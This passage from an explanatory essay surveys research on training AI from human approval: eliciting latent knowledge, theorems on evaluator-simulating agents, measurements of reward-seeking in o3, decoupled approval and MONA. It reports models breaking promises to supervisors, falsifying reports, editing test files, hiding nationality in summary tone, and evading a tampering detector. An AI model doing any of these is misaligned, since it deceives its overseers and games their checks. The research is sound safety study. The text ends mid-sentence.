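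Comparing a model only before and after all its training may also not show which stage caused a change. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies summaries that misrepresent their sources by comparing versions of a model from each stage, including preference training and later reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The finished model writes a fixed set of faithful and unfaithful summaries, and each version is scored on how strongly it prefers the faithful ones. Because every version judges the same summaries, differences in the scores reflect the versions' preferences rather than their writing ability. The same method could show whether preference training makes a model favour convincing wrong answers or whether it already favoured them.

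Naveed and Fain measured both the accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini and users' ratings of it. They changed only the model's instructions, so their results cannot show how training on those ratings would affect it.

In another recent comparison, approval and performance mostly agreed. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) compared the benchmark scores of seven audio models with how satisfied people were after using them, and found a correlation of 0.851. The researchers suggest that the remaining difference may arise because benchmarks measure different qualities from those users value. With only seven models, the estimate is imprecise: a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.98. The models also differed for many reasons, and nobody had trained them to maximise these ratings. A developer can reasonably use satisfaction to choose among such models, but by Goodhart's law the correlation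 may weaken once models are trained to increase satisfaction itself.

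## Whether a model learns the truth or the evaluator's verdict

Even correct feedback can leave open whether a model learns to give true answers or answers the evaluator would judge correct. If she judged every training answer correctly, both kinds of answer earned the same reward, and nobody would see which the model had learned to give until it met a question she gets wrong.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of training a model to report what it knows in such cases. The knowledge is latent because the model uses it to make predictions but does not state it. The problem is usually called ELK, after the paper's title.

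### The guarded diamond

In one example, an AI system controls the many devices in a vault that protects a diamond, and people watch through a camera. Part of the system, the predictor, takes the latest footage and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera would show if the system carried out the plan. People judge the predicted footage, and the system looks for plans whose footage they would like.

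This is approval-based selection, so people can rate a plan that tampers with the camera as highly as one that keeps the diamond safe. But the predictor must represent the tampering, or it could not predict what the camera would show afterwards. If people could get a truthful answer from the predictor about whether the diamond would still be there, they could reject the plan without understanding how it worked.

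The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They train it on easy cases, in which a weaker AI ran the vault and people are sure what happened. Two very different reporters would get all of these cases right:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
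- The human simulator looks only at the plan and the footage, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

Their answers to "Is the diamond still there?" differ only when the camera misleads people.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
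| A thief hacks the camera and takes it | The diamond | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only cases like the first two, both reporters have the same training error, and it is not obvious which one training would produce. If the labellers make mistakes that the human simulator can predict, the simulator copies them and so scores better than the direct translator.

More cameras would make people harder to fool. Christiano and colleagues favour using them but don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might find a plan that deceives every sensor. They also think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

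### Better data and simpler reporters

Christiano and colleagues test each proposed training method by looking for a conceivable case in which it produces a dishonest reporter. A single case, however unlikely, is enough for them to reject the method, because they want one that still works when AI systems are far more capable than people. A method that fails this test might still work on most real models.

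One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. A reporter that copies the watchers' beliefs would make errors in training. But a reporter could avoid those errors by checking for every trick a person might think of, and it would still miss a trick that relied on physics no person understands.

AI assistants could teach the labellers more so that they could label harder cases. But the same problem returns if the assistants need far more computation to explain some of what the vault's AI learns than it took to train that AI.

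Developers could instead penalise complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while the direct translator only has to find the relevant facts in the predictor, so the penalty might favour the direct translator, which is the honest reporter. But the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, and translation can become more complicated as the predictor grows and its concepts become less like human ones. Beyond some point, the penalty would favour the human simulator.

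A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The direct translator can reuse the predictor's computation, while the human simulator has to work out separately what a person would infer. This advantage disappears if the training questions are easy for the human simulator, but Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some set of questions would be hard enough to make the direct translator faster.

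The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest for further proposals, which drew 197 entries and awarded 32 prizes. An entry could win by getting past the counterexamples already listed, without solving the problem. One winning idea starts with a thief who puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. If he does this faster on each attempt, the screen eventually goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. The human simulator then suddenly switches from "no" to "yes", although the world has hardly changed, so training could penalise abrupt changes of answer.

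The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" changes a sentence only slightly but can make it describe a very different world, so an honest reporter would also have to change its answer abruptly. The Alignment Research Center found a counterexample to each of the main groups of proposals, though some needed more pessimistic assumptions than others.

### Two theorems about the evaluator's mistakes

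Friedl and colleagues prove two results about when training on an evaluator's verdicts produces an evaluation simulator, their more general term for the human simulator. In their example, an agent learns from a human engineer's labels to predict whether pieces of code are correct. The developers hope that it will also accurately label code whose failures are too subtle for the engineer to detect.

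Let Y be whether the code is really correct, E the engineer's verdict and x what the agent observes. The agent earns 1 if its answer matches E and 0 otherwise. An honest agent gives its best guess about Y, while an evaluation simulator gives its best guess about E. The engineer's mistakes are learnable if, somewhere in training, these two answers differ:

argmax_y P(E = y | x) ≠ argmax_y P(Y = y | x).

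Here argmax_y means the value of y with the highest probability, calculated from the true structure of the environment.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. An agent is robustly capable if it gets the highest possible expected reward under every distribution of cases being considered. Since the reward depends on matching the evaluator's verdict, the answer with the highest expected reward is always the most probable verdict. An honest agent gives a different answer when the mistake is learnable, so it loses reward and is not robustly capable.

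Suppose the agent can recognise a timing bug, and the engineer passes code with this bug 60% of the time. An honest agent calls the code incorrect and receives an average reward of 0.4, while an evaluation simulator calls it correct and receives 0.6. If the engineer passed such code only 40% of the time, both agents would call it incorrect, because that would bring more reward. The engineer's mistakes are therefore harmless in this example as long as the engineer is right more often than wrong about every kind of code the agent can distinguish. This condition usually holds when mistakes are random slips, but it fails when most evaluators share a misconception.

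The other theorem applies when an engineer judges every training case correctly but would misjudge others, such as code written to fool her. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training cases, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare the goals of matching Y and matching E. Both reward the same behaviour in training, so an agent with either goal is robustly capable there, but they require different answers on the deceptive code.

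This rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not make dishonesty likely. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The conclusion that it may produce a simulator is therefore close to the assumption. The theorem adds that perfect feedback gives developers no reason to exclude the simulator. Training might still produce an honest agent every time, perhaps because honest answers are easier to learn. If developers could establish this, the strategy would no longer be indifferent and the theorem would not apply. They might also be able to use evidence from inside the model, since the result concerns only strategies that depend on behaviour.

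Several other assumptions limit the results. The agent and the developers must describe the world with the same variables, and each question must refer clearly to one of them. Friedl and colleagues point out that without this assumption, even defining an honest answer can be hard. They also assume that the evaluator has a correct model of the world and errs only through lack of information, which they call too optimistic.

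The theorem about learnable mistakes also assumes that an answer doesn't affect anything else that determines the reward, so it doesn't cover persuasion. The engineer reaches her verdict independently of the agent's answer, but the judges in Wen and colleagues' reading task decided after reading the model's arguments. Real training also stops short of the highest possible reward, so a real model might simulate its evaluator on some questions and answer honestly on others.

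Rewarding accurate answers does not remove the problem. Scoring rules can make honesty a forecaster's best policy, but someone has to check the outcome and give the reward. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) requires a model to stay honest even when nobody can check its answer and it gets no reward.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Good behaviour alone doesn't show whether a model is following its developers' intentions or its grader, the process that scores its outputs, because both usually favour the same behaviour. Researchers can test which one it follows by changing what the model believes the grader rewards and checking whether its behaviour changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used this method. It defines reward-seeking as the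 degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

The post that accompanies the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example. A user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

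Stating the grader's preference in the prompt makes the test unreliable, because a model may infer that it is a trap and choose whatever it predicts the testers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the belief about the grader's preference into the model, using about 4,600 fictional documents for each preference, such as news articles, internal memos and textbooks. The documents described what people or graders wanted but not how AI models behaved, so the model could not copy the behaviour from them.

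Teaching the model only the grader's preference would also leave its motive unclear. If it learned that the grader liked list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, it might use them because it assumed that users liked them too. The researchers therefore also taught it that either users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law favored the opposite.

They trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader wanted a feature f and the other party wanted the opposite, while the second copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is

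rate_f(grader wants f, other party wants the opposite) − rate_f(grader wants the opposite, other party wants f),

where rate_f is the share of outputs with the feature. If the two copies used list comprehensions 70% and 30% of the time, the grader gap would be 40 percentage points. A negative gap means that the model sides with the other party. A gap of zero could mean that it ignores both or that they influence it equally. When averaging over features, the researchers compared log-odds instead of percentages, because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% cannot move much further.

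They measured the gap in four versions of o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The features were coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose from the earliest version to the latest, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between pairs of other parties changed less, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. The rise was clear on short Python problems, but smaller and less certain on some of the other tests.

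Højmark and colleagues then used documents in which honesty conflicted with finishing a task. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete its coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
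|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents claimed that OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference to the grader. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task did not make the late version much more dishonest, because it had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents. Its behavior changed much more when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents also claimed that leadership preferred it to finish the task. In one transcript, which the researchers selected as an example, a late version taught that the grader rewarded finishing the task recalled that leadership condemned broken commitments. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, made the promise and broke it.

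The other honesty test measured whether the same models would falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences. The gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one scenario, but both tests used the same trained copies, so any flaws in the documents would affect both.

To validate the measure, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps correctly showed which party each version had learned to please. The results were also mostly correct on three other tests, except that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

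They also measured two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained with rewards they could exploit. Both had learned to pass coding tasks by changing the test files. On short Python problems, the average grader gap for list comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in Redwood's version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents did not mention changing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned a more general tendency to follow the grader.

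These results show that behaviour can depend on an expected verdict, and that this dependence grew during one real training run. They come from short tasks and a single family of OpenAI models that had not yet had safety training, so they do not measure how the released o3 behaves. The graders were automated, and training on human ratings might have a different effect. A small gap would be hard to interpret, because the model might not have absorbed the documents or might not recall them during the task. Training on the documents could also change the model in unintended ways.

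Reward-seeking would make ordinary safety tests less informative. A model might behave well only because it expects the test to reward this, and training against a particular fault might teach it only that graders now penalise that fault. Newer models also show signs of grader awareness. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected such awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though this does not show that the model was acting to satisfy the grader.

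### Scientist AI

Another approach is to stop training the model on verdicts about its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would learn to explain observations instead of pleasing people. It would favour compact, human-readable theories that explain those observations through hidden causes.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent design. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a context x and a statement y and estimates the probability that y is true. The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by updating a set of starting beliefs on all the data.

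Before training, the developers would rewrite most of the text to record who made each claim. If the business owner had written that her contract would make money, the data would contain "the owner wrote that the contract will make money". The Predictor would then have to treat "the contract will make money" as a separate, hidden statement that might explain why she wrote it. Users could ask how probable that statement is, instead of what someone like her would say.

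Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that no training signal may depend on what the Predictor's answers cause after release. Developers could not reward it for satisfying users, or even choose between two versions by how well each performed in use, so training would not reward it for flattering its owner. The Predictor could still forecast the effects of an answer, and a separate program could use those forecasts to withhold answers that seemed too dangerous.

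Removing the reward for approval does not by itself ensure that the hidden statement means what its words say. The data rarely show whether such a statement is true, so the Predictor might instead learn to estimate what a well-informed person would conclude. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the literal meaning, because a single fact can explain many people's claims and so gives a more compact explanation, but they present this as an assumption that needs testing. Christiano and colleagues' objection to penalising complexity applies here, since the simplest explanation in the model's own terms may not match human concepts.

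The design tries to keep the model's reasoning close to human concepts by having it propose intermediate statements in ordinary language and estimate the probability of each. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the model might still hold beliefs it could not express this way, and that ELK is "not fully resolved".

Friedl and colleagues claim in a single sentence that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI that are not meant to be agents. Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include the Predictor, but their two theorems about evaluators assume a reward for matching a verdict, which Scientist AI would not have.

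A more general lemma in the same paper fits better. If the training data fit two goals equally well, a training strategy that is indifferent between them may produce a system that pursues the wrong one. For Scientist AI, these goals could be estimating what is true and estimating what informed people would conclude. Bengio and colleagues' assumption about compact explanations amounts to assuming that training would not be indifferent between the two, so the lemma applies only if that assumption fails. Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both papers, so they are not the work of rival groups.

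Bengio and colleagues argue that their design can be safe even if ELK remains unsolved. They prove that, under certain conditions,

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among possible Predictors with a similar training error, and C limits how much training can increase that share. The paper argues that R should be tiny because the harms it considers would take many coordinated errors or very large ones. It argues that C should be small because training never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world. Both arguments concern a system that nobody has fully specified yet. For example, the paper gives requirements for rewriting the data but no finished algorithm.

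The bound also does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. One wrong estimate could lead the business owner to sign a bad contract, so her protection would depend on how accurate the Predictor is and whether it withholds an answer when it is uncertain.

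## When choosing by approval is safer than choosing by effects

An adviser that chooses by effects can do serious harm if it has the wrong goal or a wrong causal model. Suppose the business owner's adviser has access to her email and could cancel the contract in her name without asking. She would never sign, so her expected loss would fall from $50,000 to zero. In the adviser's causal model, the effect is +50, in thousands of dollars, compared with +40 for a warning. If the model leaves out a 30% chance that the other company sues her and wins $150,000, the real effect is only +5. Even if nobody sues, the adviser has made a decision that belonged to her, and V leaves this out because it measures only money. She could not have calculated these effects herself, but she would have rejected the plan as soon as she heard it.

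A more capable system could find worse plans. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that learns to make money with a computer and discovers that it can send people ransomware, which locks their files until they pay. The agent's causal model may be correct, since ransomware does earn money. A scanner that checks outgoing code would probably catch the first attempts. But if training penalises the agent each time the scanner catches the ransomware, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

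### Christiano's approval-directed agent

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed an agent that would avoid such plans. The agent estimates how an evaluator would rate each available action if she considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. This is the highest-approval rule, applied to considered ratings instead of quick reactions such as a thumbs-up.

Christiano favored approval mainly because developers would not have to specify a goal correctly in advance. An agent with the wrong goal might never correct it, and would have a reason to hide the mistake from people who could. An approval-directed agent would respond to an unforeseen situation in whatever way the evaluator would approve of, so nobody would need to decide the right response until the situation arose. It would also accept changes to its design, or let people switch it off, if the evaluator rated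 those actions highly. In Christiano's example, an agent could take its user's brain apart to learn everything in it. An agent with the goal of satisfying the user's wishes might value that information, but an approval-directed agent would need little intelligence to predict that the user would not approve.

He also expected failures to be milder. If the evaluator were apathetic and rated actions superficially, the agent would do careless work, and people would soon notice. In an essay published on the website Arbital, he adds that even a crude model of people predicts that they would not approve of being killed. Many imperfect models would therefore still lead an agent to ask before doing anything drastic, giving people a chance to correct it.

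Wen and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt the prediction about superficial ratings, because training produced mistakes that hurried judges were less likely to notice. But a persuasive wrong answer about a reading passage is still far less harmful than the plans Christiano wanted to rule out.

Christiano also reports on Arbital that the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that a model would correctly predict even whether people approve of being killed. A model might learn that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, get utility slightly wrong, and conclude that people would approve of an action that kills them. Christiano replied that any human would find this prediction comically bad, so they disagree about how hard it would be for a machine to notice the mistake.

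The drawback of the proposal is that the agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the evaluator, so its decisions are limited by the weaker judge of the two. Christiano gives the example of chess, where an agent should play moves that are actually good rather than moves the evaluator thinks are good. If she would reject a queen sacrifice that wins twelve moves later, an approval-directed agent won't play it, even if it can see the win. Christiano hoped to reduce this problem by strengthening the evaluator. She could consult AI assistants, delegate to experts, or spend days on a decision that the agent had made in seconds.

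### What the evaluator needs to know

A person might have to work out what kind of society she wants and what she ultimately values before she can judge whether a possible future is good. Christiano argues that judging an action requires much less, because the evaluator only needs to know what the AI knows.

In his example, an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The evaluator could find out for certain which one if she investigated for long enough, but to guide the AI well, she only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think. If she has at least as much evidence and time as the AI, it does as well by predicting her judgement as by predicting where the diamond is.

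This follows from a basic rule of probability. Let D mean that the diamond is in box A, and let I be the AI's evidence and H the evaluator's. Suppose both start from the same beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule, and she rates each box by the probability that it contains the diamond. If H includes everything in I, then

E[P(D | H) | I] = P(D | I).

The rating the AI expects from her therefore equals its own probability. For example, if it thinks A is 70% likely and knows that she has looked inside, it expects her to rate A at 1 with probability 0.7 and at 0 with probability 0.3. The average is 0.7, so it chooses A, as it would have without her.

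The equation can fail when the AI has evidence that the evaluator lacks. Suppose the AI has X-rayed the boxes and is 95% sure that the diamond is in A. The evaluator has seen only a label, which makes her 80% sure it is in B. She rates B higher, so an approval-directed AI opens B and finds the diamond 5% of the time. The AI could tell her about the X-ray, but getting it to report such evidence honestly is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

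The scale of the evaluator's ratings also matters. Christiano describes an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge. The agent thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that the evaluator knows whether it will. If she rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If she instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.999 and a fatal crossing 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99 but the detour has 0.999, so the agent takes the detour. Her ratings now reflect how much worse a collapse is than a delay.

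### Searching for actions that mislead the evaluator

A powerful search can find actions that the evaluator rates highly by mistake. One critic of Christiano's proposal imagined a computer that simulates her, shows the simulation a detailed description of every possible plan, and picks the plan that the simulation rates highest. Some description would manipulate the simulation into approving. The plan need not be useful, because the simulation rates it after only reading about it. Rating single actions instead of long plans would leave less room for such manipulation, but would not rule it out.

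Ryan Carey raised a similar problem on Arbital. An agent searching for the highest-rated action could leave the range of ordinary human actions and find catastrophic ones. Unlike a quantilizer, approval-direction has nothing to keep the agent within that range.

In reply, Christiano proposed applying approval to the agent's internal decisions as well. The agent would carry out each step of its reasoning because the evaluator would approve of it, not because it would lead to a high rating. She would not approve of a search for descriptions that fool her, so the agent would not start one. The lowest-level operations, such as moving data in memory, would simply follow the program.

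Another critic answered that this only moves the evaluator's errors to individual steps of reasoning, which she can also misjudge. It is also unclear how to build such an agent, because ordinary training rewards a model for its outputs without letting anyone approve each internal step. Christiano originally thought that a search which judged candidate agents only by their behaviour could not produce an approval-directed agent. He later changed his mind and made this kind of search a research priority.

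### Approval now and reward for later approval

An agent can receive approval at every step and still have a reason to manipulate its evaluator if it chooses actions to increase the total of all the ratings it will collect, rather than choosing each action for that action's rating alone.

Suppose an agent keeps the business owner's accounts. On the first day, it can either check invoices or redesign her daily report so that its mistakes no longer show. She sees little use in a new report, so she rates the redesign lower than checking invoices, but after the redesign she rates the agent's work more highly.

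| First action | Rating on the first day | Rating on the second day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check invoices | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Redesign the report | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

An agent that maximises the total rating redesigns the report, while one that maximises only the current day's rating checks the invoices. An agent trained on the total is rewarded for preparing the evaluator over several steps, but one trained on each rating alone is rewarded for this only if the preparation itself looks good to her.

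An action can also corrupt its own rating if the owner rates it afterward. She could prevent this by rating each proposed action beforehand, but the agent would then have to wait for her at every step.

### Decoupled approval

A method called decoupled approval gives similar protection without the wait. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, have the agent carry out one action while it asks for a rating of another. One version works as follows:

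1. Observe the current state s.
2. Draw an action a and a query k independently from the policy π(s).
3. Carry out a, which leads to a new state, and receive a rating d̃ of k, which tampering may have corrupted.
4. Change the policy's parameters θ by α · d̃ · ∇_θ log π_θ(k | s), where α sets the size of the change.

The last step makes k more likely in proportion to its rating, but it does not directly reinforce a, the action that might have tampered with the rating.

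Suppose an agent is equally likely to work or to press a button that adds 10 to the next rating. Working deserves a rating of 1 and pressing the button deserves 0. If the agent asked for a rating of the action it had just taken, it would receive 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button. If it instead drew the action to be rated independently of the action it took, half of the ratings for each action would be 10 too high. Working would then average 6 and pressing the button 5, so training would favour working by the correct margin.

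Uesato and colleagues prove that this kind of corruption does not change the expected update from what it would be with honest ratings. The added amount does not depend on k, and ∇_θ log π_θ(k | s) averages to zero over the queries, so their product also averages to zero.

The proof does not cover an action that inflates only ratings of itself. If the button adds 10 only to ratings of pressing it, and the agent presses it with probability p, those ratings average 10p. Training then favours pressing whenever p is above 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling still helps when such actions are rare, but they have not proved it. They also assume that the evaluator's approval is accurate before anyone tampers with it, so decoupling does not help if she sincerely prefers a flattering answer.

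The researchers tested the method in REALab, a simulated world in which an agent collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks represented the agent's feedback as a number, so the agent could change its feedback by moving them. The approval ratings came from a neural network that had learned from the true rewards, not from people. The researchers trained agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and with policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

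| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

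Most of the improvement appeared when the agent learned from approval one step at a time, before decoupling was added. This agent tampered if it came across a block on its way to the apples, but it did not go looking for one. Some of this improvement may have come from the approval ratings, which already contained information about how to do the task well. The last row suggests that the agent touched the blocks by accident in about 6% of episodes.

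The detector had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent. When Uesato and colleagues trained a new agent against it, the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Something similar might happen with the ransomware scanner.

### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, apply one-step training to language models in a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The optimisation is myopic because later rewards do not influence the training of an earlier action, but the evaluator considers how useful that action is likely to be later, which makes the approval non-myopic.

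In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected sum of later rewards,

whereas MONA favours the action that maximises

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a).

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. She must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA gives the agent no incentive to control states or rewards after the current step, while ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control all of them. MONA is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent must combine at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for the current step, for example by making the evaluator think an action will turn out well. It could also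 start a multi-step hack by accident, or pursue one because of something else in its training.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards.

In the programming setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another language model graded the tests for correctness but was not instructed to check how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. For example, a test might check only that an empty list gives zero, which a program that always returns zero would pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

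In the loan setting, the same model first summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the applicant. The researchers made nationality a perfect guide to the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow gave the right answer only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably but questioned the same finances when the applicant was English. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced this model's accuracy but hardly affected the accuracy of the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

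The penalty for mentioning nationality probably didn't teach the model to hide it. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, so the agent could earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, cites published figures for a neural-network agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced this hack 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. MONA produced no hacks and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

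These settings show that the method can work, but the researchers designed them to make multi-step hacking possible. In a fourth setting, an auction, they expected agents to learn to collude under ordinary reinforcement learning. The agents tried several ways of colluding but did not settle on any, so the comparison was inconclusive.

The programming result also depended on the grader. David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, told Filan in a podcast interview that a grader that checked only correctness would have rated easy and thorough tests about equally. He thinks the language model they used as the grader rated thorough tests slightly higher. MONA removes the reward for preparing an easy second step, but it needs an evaluator that rates the better first step at least slightly higher.

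### How the evaluator forms her approval

One-step training loses its advantage if approval depends on the action's actual results. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan setting by giving each summary to a fixed copy of the decision model and using its output as the approval signal. The summarising model again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because the fixed copy responded to it. Feedback given after seeing an action's results can create the same incentive, so the researchers prefer evaluators to predict how useful an action will be.

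Prediction can also fail if the evaluator correctly expects a good result but does not see how the agent will get it. Filan gave Lindner an example, which he attributed to the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI writes the first paragraph of a book and the evaluator imagines how the rest will go. She approves because she expects the book to sell well, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. Lindner agreed that one-step training could reward this, but thought it unlikely that a person would foresee the good result without noticing the bad way it would be achieved. He accepted that a prediction market might fail in this way, because traders who noticed a hack would forecast the high reward it would bring.

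Heath replaced the ideal evaluator in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. Two simple models predicted how likely each action was to lead to intended behaviour or to hacking, and the difference between their predictions served as approval. The best run produced no hacks, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The agent trained for at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that can hardly do the task has little opportunity to hack, so the result does not yet show that learned approval is safe.

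### What one-step approval gives up and what it leaves unsolved

MONA can improve on human performance. Suppose r^A is the value an expert would go on to achieve after the agent's action. If the agent chooses the action with the highest r^A at every step, it earns at least as much expected reward as the expert, and possibly more. But the agent will not learn an excellent strategy whose merit the evaluator cannot see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues think that AlphaGo's Move 37 would have been difficult, if not impossible, to learn this way.

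Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure. The move surprised the commentators, but they did not dismiss it, and AlphaGo's opponent, Lee Sedol, thought about it for a long time. A top player might therefore have rated it fairly highly, though a good amateur probably would not have. Filan proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expected the program to become much better than its evaluator, because people can recognise good ideas they would not have had themselves.

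Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems whose plans people could no longer evaluate reliably. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking.

MONA does not prevent flattery, because a model can flatter in a single step. Lindner told Filan that RLHF is "kind of MONA already", since developers usually train on one response at a time. Much of the sycophancy in today's assistants therefore arose under training that was close to myopic. In the programming setting, a model could also cheat in one step by writing a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs.

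How much MONA prevents therefore depends on how long a step is. Lindner suggested making steps as long as possible without giving the model time to cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not undo. For a research agent, this might mean evaluating its work after an hour instead of a day. Shorter steps are easier to judge, but even in a very short step the model can write something false that the evaluator wants to hear.

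The highest-approval rule would stop the business owner's adviser from cancelling the contract behind her back, but would still lead it to endorse signing. The adviser could instead treat low approval as a veto and choose the remaining action with the best expected effect. With a pass mark of 0.5, this rules out the secret cancellation and selects the warning, which is worth +40. A pass mark of 0.65 also rules out the warning, leaving the list of points on both sides as the best option, worth +10.

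## Asking for feedback after the consequences are known

The business owner would probably rate her adviser differently once the contract had lost her money. Training can seldom wait for real outcomes, so Liang and colleagues, in *RLHS*, propose simulating them. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a user talks to the assistant and decides what to do. A world model, a system that predicts the results of actions, then simulates what happens next. The evaluator rates the assistant only after seeing the simulated outcome.

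### Foresight value and hindsight value

Let s be the state of the world when the conversation ends, including whether the contract is bad. Let z be the user's state of mind, which determines what she does next. EU(s, z) is her expected utility if the world is in state s and she acts on z.

- Foresight value is the average of EU(s, z) over possible states, weighted by the user's own beliefs.
- Hindsight value is the same average, weighted by the world model's probabilities.

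The assistant's words change z and therefore what the user does. In the foresight value, they also change her prediction of how her decision will turn out. The hindsight value removes this second influence as long as the world model's beliefs don't depend on what the assistant said, so Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

In the contract example, the owner expects a gain of 50 (in thousands of dollars) and signs 80% of the time after an endorsement and 10% of the time after a warning. The foresight values are therefore +40 for the endorsement and +5 for the warning. If a world model predicts the real loss of 100, the hindsight values are −80 and −10, so the warning ranks first. The warning still ranks first if the world model is uncertain, as long as it assigns a probability above one third to the loss and the remaining probability to a gain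 of 50.

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how much of the future an evaluator needs to see. They define utility as a sum of rewards over time, in which a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its full value, with γ between 0 and 1. If all rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and the evaluator sees N steps of the outcome, then her estimate of the difference in utility between two policies is wrong by at most

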